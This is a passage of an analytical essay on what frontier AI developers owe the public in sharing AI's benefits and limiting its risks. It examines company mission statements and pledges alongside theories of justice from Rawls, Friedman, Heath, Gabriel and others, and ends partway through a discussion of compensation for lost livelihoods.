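# What AI developers owe in sharing benefits and limiting risks, and on what principles

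## What AI developers have promised and what it means to owe it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. In late 2026, frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three have publicly stated in writing that they do this work for the good of humanity. Many companies make similar claims, but few expect so much wealth from their product or warn so strongly about its dangers. Anthropic does not yet make a profit, but its shares began trading in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for that share sale that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to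 society" unless companies develop and deploy it responsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

AI developers have promised both to share the benefits of AI and to limit its risks. A benefit-sharing commitment is a developer's promise to pass on money, ownership, access or other gains from AI to people who are not its investors or staff. A safety commitment is a developer's promise to limit the risks of its systems, for instance by testing them, or by delaying or stopping work under stated conditions.

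### The missions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its 2018 Charter, it said its mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The business has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* still opens with the mission sentence.

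Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its purpose is stated in its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) compared the certificate's versions. In the 2021 version, the company wanted advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later versions, its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The founders saw no conflict between this purpose and profit, because they believed that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Google DeepMind's version is the shortest, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and appears on its website, for example in *Finding humour in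 AI*.

The three mission statements sound alike, but OpenAI's is the most ambitious. It aims to "ensure" that something benefits "all" of humanity, a result that a developer could work impeccably and still not achieve. Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to a manner of working (responsibly) and a purpose. Anthropic made a point of saying in its prospectus that it could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose, as the Los Angeles Times noted. None of the three missions specifies a quantity, so a developer could cite almost any useful product as evidence of success. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* made much the same complaint about Anthropic's filing, which leaves the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society.

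OpenAI used to be more specific. American non-profits describe their mission every year in a tax filing, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's filings. Her main finding is that the latest one, which covers 2024, no longer mentions safety. For the question of sharing, it matters at least as much that the latest filing no longer mentions evenness. In every earlier filing, OpenAI wanted benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The current sentence would be satisfied if everyone gained a little and a few people gained nearly everything. OpenAI says it changed the words to serve the same goal, and the current sentence had already appeared in its 2018 Charter.

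In 2017, the non-profit Future of Life Institute convened a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. One of them, the broader Shared Benefit Principle, is that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) asked several researchers about the principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought it implicitly assumed consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of results makes an act right. He worried that such reasoning can justify severe harm to a small group whenever the larger community is happier overall as a result.

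Lin has a point about the wording, since "as many people as possible" is a phrase about maximising, but someone who believes in rights can also want AI to help as many people as possible while refusing to violate anyone's rights to achieve it. Nothing in the principle makes the number of people helped override every other duty. The psychologist Joshua Greene, one of its supporters, read it as a claim more about ownership than about adding up results. He saw it as a way to tell whoever gets advanced AI first that "It's not yours", before anyone knows who that will be. Two people could therefore endorse the principle for different reasons, one because spreading the gains does the most good and the other because the gains never belonged to the builder alone. They would disagree if a developer proposed to keep most of the money and do a great deal of good with the rest.

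The principle also leaves open who has to act on it. Susan Craw, an AI researcher, told Conn that she agreed with it for AI technologies "taken as a whole", not for each one separately. Her reading is sensible, since a system for reading lung scans does not need to help everybody. But on this reading, no single developer breaks the principle by sharing nothing, so long as the benefits of AI as a whole are spread some other way. Promises by particular companies could close this gap by making those companies responsible for sharing.

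### Four kinds of commitment

Some commitments are about money or ownership. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new fund for public purposes (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Such a promise is comparatively easy to check because the shares can be counted.

It is harder to tell whether a developer has kept a promise of access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote as OpenAI's chief executive that its goal is to put truly general AI into the hands of as many people as possible. But OpenAI sells AI, so it also has a commercial reason to reach everyone, and Altman presents even its huge purchases of computing power as driven by a belief in universal prosperity. This doesn't make the commitment insincere, but growth in the number of users is poor evidence that OpenAI is keeping it, unless that growth includes people whom a company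 interested only in revenue would have passed over.

OpenAI's Charter also contains a promise to limit risk. OpenAI feared that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a substantive promise, because OpenAI would have to give up a great deal to keep it. But the Charter contains no test for which rivals count as value-aligned, and OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

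The remaining kind of commitment concerns how decisions are made. Anthropic has set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect or remove a majority of the company's board, although The Korea Times also reports that a special class of stock gives seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes of all outstanding shares. An arrangement like this settles who will make decisions, but doesn't promise anyone a payment or a safer product. A commitment of this kind can also limit what decision-makers may consider. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

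### Justice, beneficence and promise

Whether a developer wrongs anyone by dropping one of these commitments, and whom, depends on why it owed what it had promised.

A developer might owe others a share of AI's benefits as a matter of justice, which concerns what people can claim. If workers who lose their jobs to AI have a just claim on part of a developer's profits, then a developer that pays them is no more generous than a borrower who repays a loan, and the amount it owes does not depend on what it feels it can spare. By contrast, Kant treated beneficence, or doing good to others, as an imperfect duty: people must make the good of others one of their aims, but have some freedom to choose whom to help, how, and how much. Mill drew a similar distinction. He held that justice covers what a particular person can demand as a right, and that nobody has a right to another's generosity.

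A promise can create an obligation, so that a company owes what would otherwise have been a gift. The company owes it on the terms it stated, and whoever received the promise can insist on it or waive it. A promise can also add to an existing obligation, as when someone promises to pay an overdue bill. But it doesn't bind a company that never made one. If promises were the only source of obligation, developers that promised less would owe less, and one that had never promised humanity anything could keep all the benefits without wronging anyone.

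The 5% pledge shows the difference. As Anthropic described it, the shares go to a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Suppose the stockholders approve, and three years later the company winds up the fund and takes the shares back.

If the public had a just claim to those shares, then members of the public may complain, and the pledge hardly matters to their case. They could have complained if Anthropic had never made it, and even if Anthropic kept it fully, they could complain that 5% was too little or went to the wrong people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that when Anthropic announced the fund, Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". He may only have been provoking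 a competitor, but taken at face value, his remark fits a claim of justice better than a view about charity, since people who are owed something do not usually want the debtor to choose among good causes on their behalf.

If the pledge was only an act of beneficence, no particular person has a grievance when the company breaks it. A charity that had hoped for a grant is disappointed, but the company has taken nothing that belonged to the charity. Onlookers can still criticize the company's character or priorities by calling it ungenerous, and the company can answer them by doing as much good in another way, such as by spending the same sum on vaccines.

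If the obligation comes from the promise, the people who may complain are those who received it. Anthropic addressed its announcement to the world at large, but most people never read it. On a common view, a promise that no one accepts is closer to a vow or a statement of plans. The clearest complaints would then come from people who relied on the pledge with the company's encouragement, such as, perhaps, an employee who turned down a better offer because of it or a government that put off a tax. The wording limits even these complaints. Anthropic wrote that it "might explore" large donations or direct payments to specific populations, so a laid-off translator could object if the fund disappeared, but not if she never received a payment. The extra 2% is at the board's discretion, so withholding it breaks no promise. If the stockholders had voted no at the start, the pledge's condition would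 not have been met, and Anthropic could not have broken it.

Developers can write such limits into a whole set of principles. Altman reserved OpenAI's freedom to update its positions and promised to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. That promise gives people grounds to complain if OpenAI changes its principles in secret, but a complaint about an open change would need some other basis.

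People with a right to complain may also need someone else to enforce their claim. When OpenAI planned to loosen its non-profit's control over the business, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. It named the public as the beneficiaries whom those officials were there to protect, so on its account everyone had a grievance, but a public official had to pursue it.

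### Fair shares and rightful deciders

A distributive principle is about who should get which benefits and bear which burdens. OpenAI's old phrase about wide and even distribution expressed one. A procedural principle is about who should make a decision and how, whatever the result. Procedural principles usually reflect a concern for legitimacy, meaning a decision-maker's right to decide for others. Legitimacy is different from deciding well or being widely accepted.

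If a few founders with a bare majority of the votes decided to send an equal share of their company's gains to every adult in the world, many people would call that distribution fair. But nobody authorised the founders to decide what the rest of humanity gets, and they could reverse the decision the next day, so everyone else would depend on their goodwill. An elected parliament would have the right to tax the same company and decide how to spend the money after an open debate and a proper vote. The result could still be unjust if it spent everything on its own citizens and nothing on poorer countries whose workers had lost their livelihoods to the company's AI systems.

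A founder could reply that people need no mandate to give away their own property. That is right if the property is theirs and the gift is pure beneficence, but not if Greene is right that part of the gains was never the company's to give. The argument over who should decide therefore rests partly on the argument over justice. The reply is also much weaker for risk, because exposing strangers to danger without consulting them is harder to justify than sending them money. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, that reviews the company's research and projects and has the chief operating officer as one of its two chairs. Even if such a group is scrupulous and decides well, that does not give it the right to accept a risk on behalf of people outside the company. Altman seems to grant something like this when he writes that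 key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not only through AI labs, though he does not say which decisions he means.

Judging commitments like these requires settling several questions, roughly in order, because the early answers constrain the later ones. The first is whether principles of justice, which philosophers mostly worked out for states, bind a company at all. The next questions are on what ground a developer owes benefits, how much it owes, in what form, and to whom. Risk needs separate treatment, since sharing profits generously may not justify endangering people. The excuse that a competitor would press ahead anyway also needs separate treatment. The remaining questions are who should decide, what could make a developer keep its promises, and whether it can keep all of them at once.

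## Deciding whether principles of justice made for states bind a company

Philosophers who ask what justice requires of companies usually start from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which he defends two principles. The first is that everyone should have the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second is that social and economic inequalities should come only with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and should bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle. An economy in which everyone grows richer still fails it if some other workable arrangement would have done more for the least advantaged.

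Rawls did not ask companies to apply the difference principle directly. If it applied directly to OpenAI, the company would have to choose every product, price and salary according to what would most help the worst-off.

### The basic structure and the firms inside it

Rawls meant his principles for what he called the basic structure, the main institutions of a society that together shape people's life chances. These include the constitution, the family, the legal forms of property and the organisation of the economy. Firms, churches, trade unions and universities are associations within this structure, and the principles apply to them only through the laws and institutions around them. Rawls's example is a church, which may expel a heretic but may not burn one, because a just state protects liberty of conscience. The church doesn't have to give its income to the poorest. In the same way,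 a company has to obey the tax, labour and competition laws that a just society would pass, but may otherwise pursue its own aims.

Rawls divided things up like this because he thought that the right principle for anything "depends on the nature of that thing", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. A utilitarian, by contrast, applies one rule (maximise utility) to the choices of people, companies and parliaments.

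Rawls also had a more practical reason, which is that a long series of fair deals can add up to an unfair society. Suppose that millions of people pay a developer $20 a month for an AI system that is worth more than that to each of them. The developer cheats nobody. But after some years it may own so much, and employers may need so few of its customers, that these people have to take whatever terms they can get. In such cases, Rawls wrote, "the invisible hand guides things in the wrong direction" (quoted in Westerstrand 2025, *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*). A seller could not prevent this by making each sale fair, or work out how each sale affects society as a whole. So taxation, inheritance law and similar institutions have to make the corrections that preserve what Rawls called background justice, which allows firms to follow fairly simple rules.

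On this view, a frontier developer does nothing unjust by keeping its profits. If the laws allow inequalities that don't help the worst-off, the injustice lies in the laws. But this argument only works if someone is actually correcting those inequalities. Norman (2015), in *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance*, points out that Rawls rejected capitalism as well as state socialism, and probably preferred a "property-owning democracy", in which ownership of capital is widespread. A company can't reasonably claim the freedom Rawls gave firms in that society while it operates in a much less equal one and lobbies to keep it that way.

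### The dispute over corporations

Singer (2015), in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, argued that the corporation is not part of the basic structure, so Rawls's principles give no guidance on how to run one. He regards this as a weakness in Rawls's theory, not as a defence of corporations. According to Westerstrand, Singer would have the state regulate businesses from above, because putting them inside the basic structure would conflict with Rawls's case for freedom of association.

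Much depends on what makes an institution part of the basic structure. If it must have the power to coerce people by law, companies don't qualify, but if a profound effect on people's lives is enough, some do. Sandrine Blanc and Ismael Al-Amoudi took the second view in 2013, arguing that companies belong in the basic structure now that welfare states have weakened and people's prospects depend more on corporate decisions. *Rawls, Associations, and the Political Conception of Justice* (1997) had already argued for including associations, based on the functions they have in democratic societies.

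The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Rawls had no good way to limit what his principles of justice cover. Rawls said he focused on the basic structure because its effects are deep, but many things without legal force also have deep effects. If effects are the test, the principles apply not only to institutions but also to ordinary personal choices, including how parents treat sons and daughters.

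Brian Berkey thinks that whether Rawls's theory applies to a company depends on whether its conduct affects people's ability to act as free and equal, not on whether it belongs to the basic structure. Westerstrand objects that this stretches Rawls's theory further than Rawls would have liked. She is probably right about Rawls, but Berkey's test is easier to use because a regulator can investigate how a company affects people, whereas Rawls deliberately left the boundaries of the basic structure vague.

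### Duties that come from the market

The economist Milton Friedman thought public aims should be left to the law, for reasons that had little to do with Rawls. In a 1970 essay in The New York Times Magazine, he argued that executives work for the stockholders and should make them as much money as possible, within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He thought an executive who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money, and he compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he considered a job for elected officials.

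Friedman's objection about spending other people's money is weak against Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are public benefit corporations, so their investors know that profit is not the only aim, and Friedman accepted that people may set up a corporation for charitable ends, such as a hospital. His comparison with taxation is a stronger objection. At the price when Anthropic's shares began trading, 5% of the company would be worth about $100 billion. Spending that much on public purposes means making choices that voters normally control, and stockholders cannot consent on voters' behalf.

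Joseph Heath, a Canadian philosopher, also begins with the case for markets but derives more demanding duties from it. In Norman's account of the argument, letting firms compete for profit is justified because competition tends towards efficiency, a state in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That justification does not hold where markets fail, for example because a factory's neighbours suffer from its pollution or because customers cannot judge what they are buying. Regulation can correct some of these failures. Where it can't, Heath holds that firms have duties beyond obeying the law, above all not to profit from the failure.

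Egalitarians have to make a concession to accept this theory. Heath grants that market prices distribute income in a way that is "pretty much arbitrary from the standpoint of justice", and he allows equality only as an external constraint on the market, such as a minimum wage. He calls efficiency a third-best principle, after strict equality and Rawls's difference principle, but he argues that a society that wants the benefits of market prices has to stop judging each transaction by either of the first two.

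Under this theory, a frontier developer has a stronger duty to limit risks than to share benefits. A translator who loses her income because an AI system translates more cheaply has lost to competition, which is how the market is meant to work, so she has no claim against the developer. A catastrophe would be different because most of the victims would have had no part in any sale, and no company could pay for the damage. A developer that skips an expensive safety test because the law doesn't require it and strangers bear most of the risk profits from a market failure, much as the factory does.

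### Firms that resemble governments

Internally, a firm resembles a small state more than a trader, because some people give orders and others obey. Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended this analogy in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016), arguing that if people should have a say in the government they live under, they should also have a say in the management they work under. The usual objections are that shareholders own the firm and that workers, unlike citizens, chose to join and may leave. A defender of the analogy can answer that owning capital does not give shareholders a right to rule people, and that many workers can't afford to leave.

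That second answer is hard to apply to engineers at a frontier developer, because rival employers compete for them. The analogy supports giving staff a vote, but the people with the most at stake in the company's decisions mostly don't work there. Staff votes might still make a developer safer if employees worry more about danger than investors do, but that argument rests on a prediction about results rather than on justice. Whether outsiders should also have a say depends on what makes authority legitimate.

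In a series of papers from 2007 onwards, Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo examined companies' power over outsiders. They noted that multinational companies often operate where governments are too weak or unwilling to protect people, and that some of these companies already provide public services or set labour standards. They concluded that such companies have taken on a political role, with political duties, and should justify their actions in open discussion with the public. A developer that writes its own rules about which dangerous capabilities to release is in a similar position where no law covers that decision.

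Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty replied, in *Accountable to Whom?*, that a company that helps to make public policy ends up supervising others, when the public ought to be supervising the company. They would leave policy-making entirely to groups that represent the people affected. This is a good objection to a developer that proposes to settle humanity's future on humanity's behalf. But a company needs no authority over anyone to restrain itself, so the objection does not apply to a developer that holds back a dangerous system because no government has told it what to do.

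The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, set a lower standard for companies. States have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company must avoid causing or contributing to abuses, and must try to prevent those directly linked to its products through its business relationships. This means looking for likely harms in advance, acting on the findings and reporting what it did. If a police force uses a developer's model to track dissidents, the developer bears some responsibility even if it never intended that use. A company's responsibility holds whether or not the local state meets its own duty, though the Principles are not themselves law. They also have no equivalent of the difference principle, so a company could follow them fully and keep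 all its gains.

### When AI becomes part of an institution

None of these theories was designed with AI in mind. Gabriel (2022) extended Rawls's theory to it in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. He was then a research scientist at DeepMind, one of the companies the argument might bind.

The argument begins with Gabriel's claim that the basic structure consists of "sociotechnical systems", in which people and technology together produce the results. For example, when a court uses a risk score to decide who gets bail, the score changes the court by changing how judges behave and who goes free. AI is already part of many such systems, including policing, welfare, lending, insurance and hiring.

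Gabriel then applies two grounds that Rawls gave for bringing a practice under principles of distributive justice. The first is the need to maintain background justice. AI systems judge people by their past choices and then widen or narrow the choices open to them, so they affect how inequality builds up. In an example Gabriel borrows from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, an engineer who studies a bridge doesn't change the bridge, but a credit-scoring system that labels someone a risk makes her loan more expensive, and so makes her more likely to default. The second ground is a profound effect on life chances, which AI systems plainly have when they help decide who keeps their food subsidies or who stays in prison. Gabriel argues that because both grounds hold, the norms for the basic structure apply to AI used in these settings.

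Four requirements follow. People must be able to know and accept the reasons for using a system, so a company's private goals cannot justify it. The system must respect basic liberties, which may now have to include privacy. It must support fair equality of opportunity, which can mean correcting for existing disadvantages as well as not adding new ones. And it must do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design would, so a system that leaves them worse off fails however efficient it is. Gabriel argues that taxes and transfers cannot fix everything afterwards, because some inequalities are easier to prevent in the design, and because a payment does not restore the self-respect of someone a system has demeaned.

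It is less clear whom these principles bind. Suppose a welfare agency buys a model to pick out suspicious claims. The agency is part of the basic structure, so it must be able to justify the model to the public and show that it didn't pass over a design that would have been better for the poorest claimants. The maker's duties derive from the agency's. Gabriel says that those who develop and deploy such systems should test them first and explain their performance in plain language. He also suggests that groups creating new technologies have "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not subvert them. None of these duties concerns what the maker does with its fee. The difference principle applies here to the system in use, so showing that the public has a claim on a developer's profits will require another argument.

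A developer's responsibility is harder to define when its model is general-purpose. Gabriel's main examples are systems that each do one job, but one model from a frontier developer may sort benefit claims for one customer and write birthday poems for another. The developer cannot choose the design that is best for the worst-off in every use. It can test for known biases, tell customers where the model is unreliable and refuse some uses, but whoever deploys the model is responsible for much of the rest.

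Gabriel is also cautious about extending the principles to systems outside the main institutions. He thinks search engines and recommendation systems probably have profound effects, but he is unsure whether they bear on background justice and calls the case for including them inconclusive. A chatbot that people consult for advice is closer to a search engine than to a bail score. The requirements on such systems are weaker. They must at least be compatible with just institutions, and if their impact is great enough, citizens may have a right to be consulted, a point Gabriel takes from the social scientist Langdon Winner.

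Westerstrand goes further and counts the providers of pervasive digital systems as institutions of the basic structure. Her best evidence is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was more likely to overstate the risk for black defendants and to understate it for white ones. The company behind it replied that it had used a different measure of fairness. In effect, a private company had chosen what fairness meant in court, and neither the judges nor the defendants could see how the tool reached its recommendations. Another of her cases is awkward for her conclusion, as she partly acknowledges, because the Dutch public sector developed the biased algorithm that falsely accused families of childcare benefit fraud.

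Westerstrand answers those who would simply regulate the companies that technology firms lobbied heavily over the European Union's AI Act, and that the effects of complex systems often become clear only after deployment. Both points are fair, but a company that fights a law is unlikely to be restrained by being told that it belongs to the basic structure. She replies that responsibility and profit go together, citing among other evidence a Deloitte survey in which 89% of senior executives agreed that their own organisation's ethical frameworks encouraged innovation, but executives' opinions of their own frameworks are poor evidence for her claim. Her points about regulation do support the more modest conclusion that obeying the law cannot be the whole of a developer's duty, especially when the developer helped to weaken the law.

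In *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher Alex John London counts private organisations among a society's basic institutions, even some that merely provide services in the market. But he also says that helping workers displaced by new technology falls to government and civil society, and is not the innovator's responsibility alone. He thus separates being part of the basic structure from owing everything that justice requires of the whole, which Westerstrand conflates. London is also concerned about harms that nobody sees because each reviewer looks at only one project. A dozen medical trials may each carry a reasonable risk while together exposing people to risks that coordination would have avoided. He extends this criticism to AI in *Challenges to Evaluating Emerging Technologies and the Need for a Justice-Led Approach*,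 and it would apply to a developer that approves its models one at a time.

### Four questions to ask about a company

The philosophers disagree about the boundary of the basic structure, but they appeal to much the same facts: whether people can leave, whether the firm sets rules that others must live by, whether it shapes their life chances, and whether the state can correct what it does. A director or regulator can check these facts without resolving the disagreement.

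The questions are better asked about each of a company's activities than about the company as a whole. A firm that sells payroll software to small businesses, for example, has customers who can switch to a competitor when their contracts end. It sets no rules for anyone beyond its terms of sale. A bug may delay people's wages, which is serious for them, but the employer still owes the money and a court can order payment. Good laws and ordinary honesty are enough for this product. If the firm adds a feature that ranks job applicants, however, the answers change for that feature, because applicants can't opt out of it and it affects whether they find work.

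Only some of the people a frontier developer affects can leave. Subscribers can cancel, but a job applicant whom an employer rejects on a model's advice doesn't have that option, and nobody can opt out of a catastrophe. The developer also sets rules, since it decides what its models refuse to do and who may use them. A business built on one of those models has to adapt to a change of terms much as it would to a change in the law, but without a vote on it. Being able to switch supplier gives the business some protection if rivals' terms are different.

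AI's effect on life chances is already clear where models help to decide about jobs, loans or benefits. Its effect through the labour market could be much larger. If AI took over most paid work, background justice would be at stake even if models played no part in such decisions. But estimates of the size of that effect are still forecasts, and the usual remedies, such as taxation, belong to the state.

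A state can correct some of a developer's failures more easily than others. A parliament that fails to tax a developer this year can tax it next year. It may find safety failures harder to correct, because officials have to understand systems that the company knows better than they do and some harms can't be undone. The case for duties that bind the company directly, even before the law requires them, is therefore stronger for limiting risks than for sharing benefits.

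The theories divide up the duties of the two firms as follows.

| Theory | Frontier developer | Payroll software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Obey the law, don't deceive anyone, and leave public aims to voters | The same |
| Rawls, as Singer reads him | Obey just laws; the two principles don't apply directly | The same |
| Heath | Don't profit from risks that outsiders bear; no duty to share gains from fair competition | Don't profit from flaws that customers cannot detect |
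| Landemore and Ferreras | Give workers a say in running the firm | The same, with more need if they have fewer other job offers |
| Scherer and Palazzo | Act where states fail to, and justify it publicly | Very little, where the state does its job |
| UN Guiding Principles | Look for and prevent rights abuses, including those linked to customers' use | The same, with much less to look for |
| Gabriel | Test and explain models used in major institutions; don't undermine just institutions | The same for the applicant-ranking feature |
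| Westerstrand | Share responsibility for social justice, as part of the basic structure | Probably none of this kind, though she knows of no measure of how profound an impact must be |

Most of the developer's duties limit what it may do to people or how it makes decisions. Only Westerstrand's view comes close to a direct duty to share gains, and it depends on the disputed claim that companies belong to the basic structure. On the other views, sharing can be left to the tax system, which is reasonable for people who live where the developer pays most of its taxes but much less so for a displaced translator elsewhere, whose government can tax little of the company's profit.

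## Choosing the ground on which benefits are owed

A developer could owe people a share of its gains even if no principle of justice for institutions applies to it, just as a builder who uses a neighbour's timber owes the neighbour for it whichever theory of just institutions is right. People who think AI developers owe such a share usually give one of five reasons: developers used other people's work, they may cause people to lose their jobs, their profits depend heavily on luck and market position, they draw on resources that belong to everyone, and they may become rich enough to do enormous good at little cost to themselves.

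Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, combine several arguments of this kind to defend the claim that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They think the overlap strengthens their conclusion, since a reader who rejects one argument may accept another. That is true, but they conclude only that everyone has a claim to something significant. The arguments imply different answers for a director who has to decide whom to pay and how much.

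### Other people's work

In June 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on "our collective intelligence", meaning the books, songs, journalism, computer code and research of many generations. He wrote that developers had mostly fed this work into their models without permission or payment, so the wealth AI generates must benefit humanity. The argument also depends on the premise that people whose work goes into a valuable product have a claim to part of its value.

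Developers depend on other people's writing. They train language models on trillions of words, most of them collected from the web for free. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write all that text from scratch, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For each of the 64 models they studied, released between 2016 and 2024, the writing would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it would have cost 300 times as much. The estimate is deliberately low. At the same rates, writing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition.

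But these sums are not debts. Hiring people to reinvent the alphabet would cost a fortune, yet nobody owes anyone that money. The same rates would also give each contributor very little, with a novelist getting $150. Sanders has said that every tweet, email and article people write is part of AI, according to Fortune (2026), but a 30-word tweet would earn its writer about six cents.

Many people also doubt that learning from a work creates any debt to its author. A novelist who grew up on library books doesn't owe their authors a percentage of her royalties. In 2025, the American judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by several authors, took a similar view of AI and held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a separate claim about pirated copies. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*,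 calls that sum a pittance compared with the trillions that AI companies hope to earn. But the money was compensation for piracy, so it is little help in judging what a fair share for contributors would be. Williams argues more persuasively that what is legal may still be unjust.

Unlike the model, the novelist won't put most of the authors she read out of work. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist whose fantasy pictures came with descriptions so detailed that they were ideal for training. Image generators then often imitated his style. Furendal thinks developers could pay artists like Rutkowski through licences, because their influence is visible, and that this wouldn't require any change in who owns the company.

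Licences would not work for most other people, because one person's data is worth almost nothing until someone combines it with everyone else's. Furendal notes that most people who sell their data through companies that help them do so earn between $5 and $15 a month. Consent is a problem too. Programmers have answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008, under terms that gave the company rights over their answers. When the company later sold AI developers access to those answers, it relied on an agreement that many users had made before they had heard of training data.

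Furendal therefore treats data as a commons, a resource that people share and nobody owns individually. He compares what developers have done with enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned common land into private property, mostly between 1600 and 1800. A villager who lost her grazing rights had a complaint whether or not she had ever improved the pasture. Furendal thinks that people's claim on AI likewise comes from their share in the commons, however little they wrote, which deals with the problem of tiny contributions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion for a more practical reason. Nobody could trace what every teacher, miner and taxpayer contributed to AI, so they think the best way to pay all of them is to share the benefits with everyone. That is a sensible way to divide the money, but it doesn't determine how much there should be to divide.

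The argument does not justify public ownership of AI companies either, as Furendal accepts. It shows that developers should compensate people, and a basic income or a one-off grant to every young adult could do that while the companies stayed private. He argues for collective ownership instead because he worries that developers could become powerful enough to undermine democratic institutions. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the idea that society as a whole produces data, but uses it mainly to argue that people should have a say in how AI is governed.

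Sanders's critics raise two main objections to the argument. Truth on the Market's *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* argues that he overlooks the skill and enterprise it takes to turn public information into a product. This is a good objection to the idea that the public owns AI outright, but not to the idea that contributors are due something, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people who contribute more may deserve more. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* objects that everything people create builds on earlier knowledge. Nobody proposes to give the public half of a bakery because it relies on arithmetic and public roads.

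The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it, and you enjoy listening from your window. Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes, since you never asked for the entertainment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that developers don't just overhear public knowledge but collect it on an industrial scale to sell what they make from it. This answers Nozick but only partly answers the bakery example, because the baker also uses arithmetic on purpose and for profit. Developers and the baker differ in degree, so the inheritance of past knowledge is a better argument for a tax on all businesses that rises with their gains than for a special debt owed by AI developers.

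Universities built most of the notable AI models until the mid-2010s, as Furendal points out, and taxpayers paid for much of that work. But they paid so that anyone could use the results, and a company that builds on a published paper is doing what the funders hoped for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to a norm among scientists that whoever draws on shared knowledge should add to it. A developer could do so by publishing research that is safe to publish and by paying for the education of future scientists, which would fit the norm better than sending each taxpayer a cheque.

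### Lost livelihoods

Someone who damages another person's property normally has to pay for the loss. If developers cause people to lose their jobs, the same principle would require them to compensate those people, wherever they live. The amount would depend on the loss, not on the developer's wealth. Suppose a translator earned $40,000 a year, but after AI systems take over her work she can find only a job that pays $25,000. She could claim $15,000 a year for as long as she would otherwise have kept her old job, and perhaps the cost of retraining.

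But as Heath's theory implies, losing out to a competitor doesn't normally give anyone a claim. If it did, the translator would owe money to every colleague she had underbid. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who lose out in a competitive examination or an overcrowded profession have no right to be spared the disappointment, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. It is also unclear why the developer should be the one to pay, since the translator's employer decided to replace her and its customers were content with machine translation.

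Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if technology executives are right that their products will destroy huge numbers of jobs, they can hardly call it unfair when the state takes over part of their companies. But predicting a loss doesn't make it an injustice. An online bookseller who correctly predicts that the local bookshop will close owes the shopkeeper no more than one who never thought about her.

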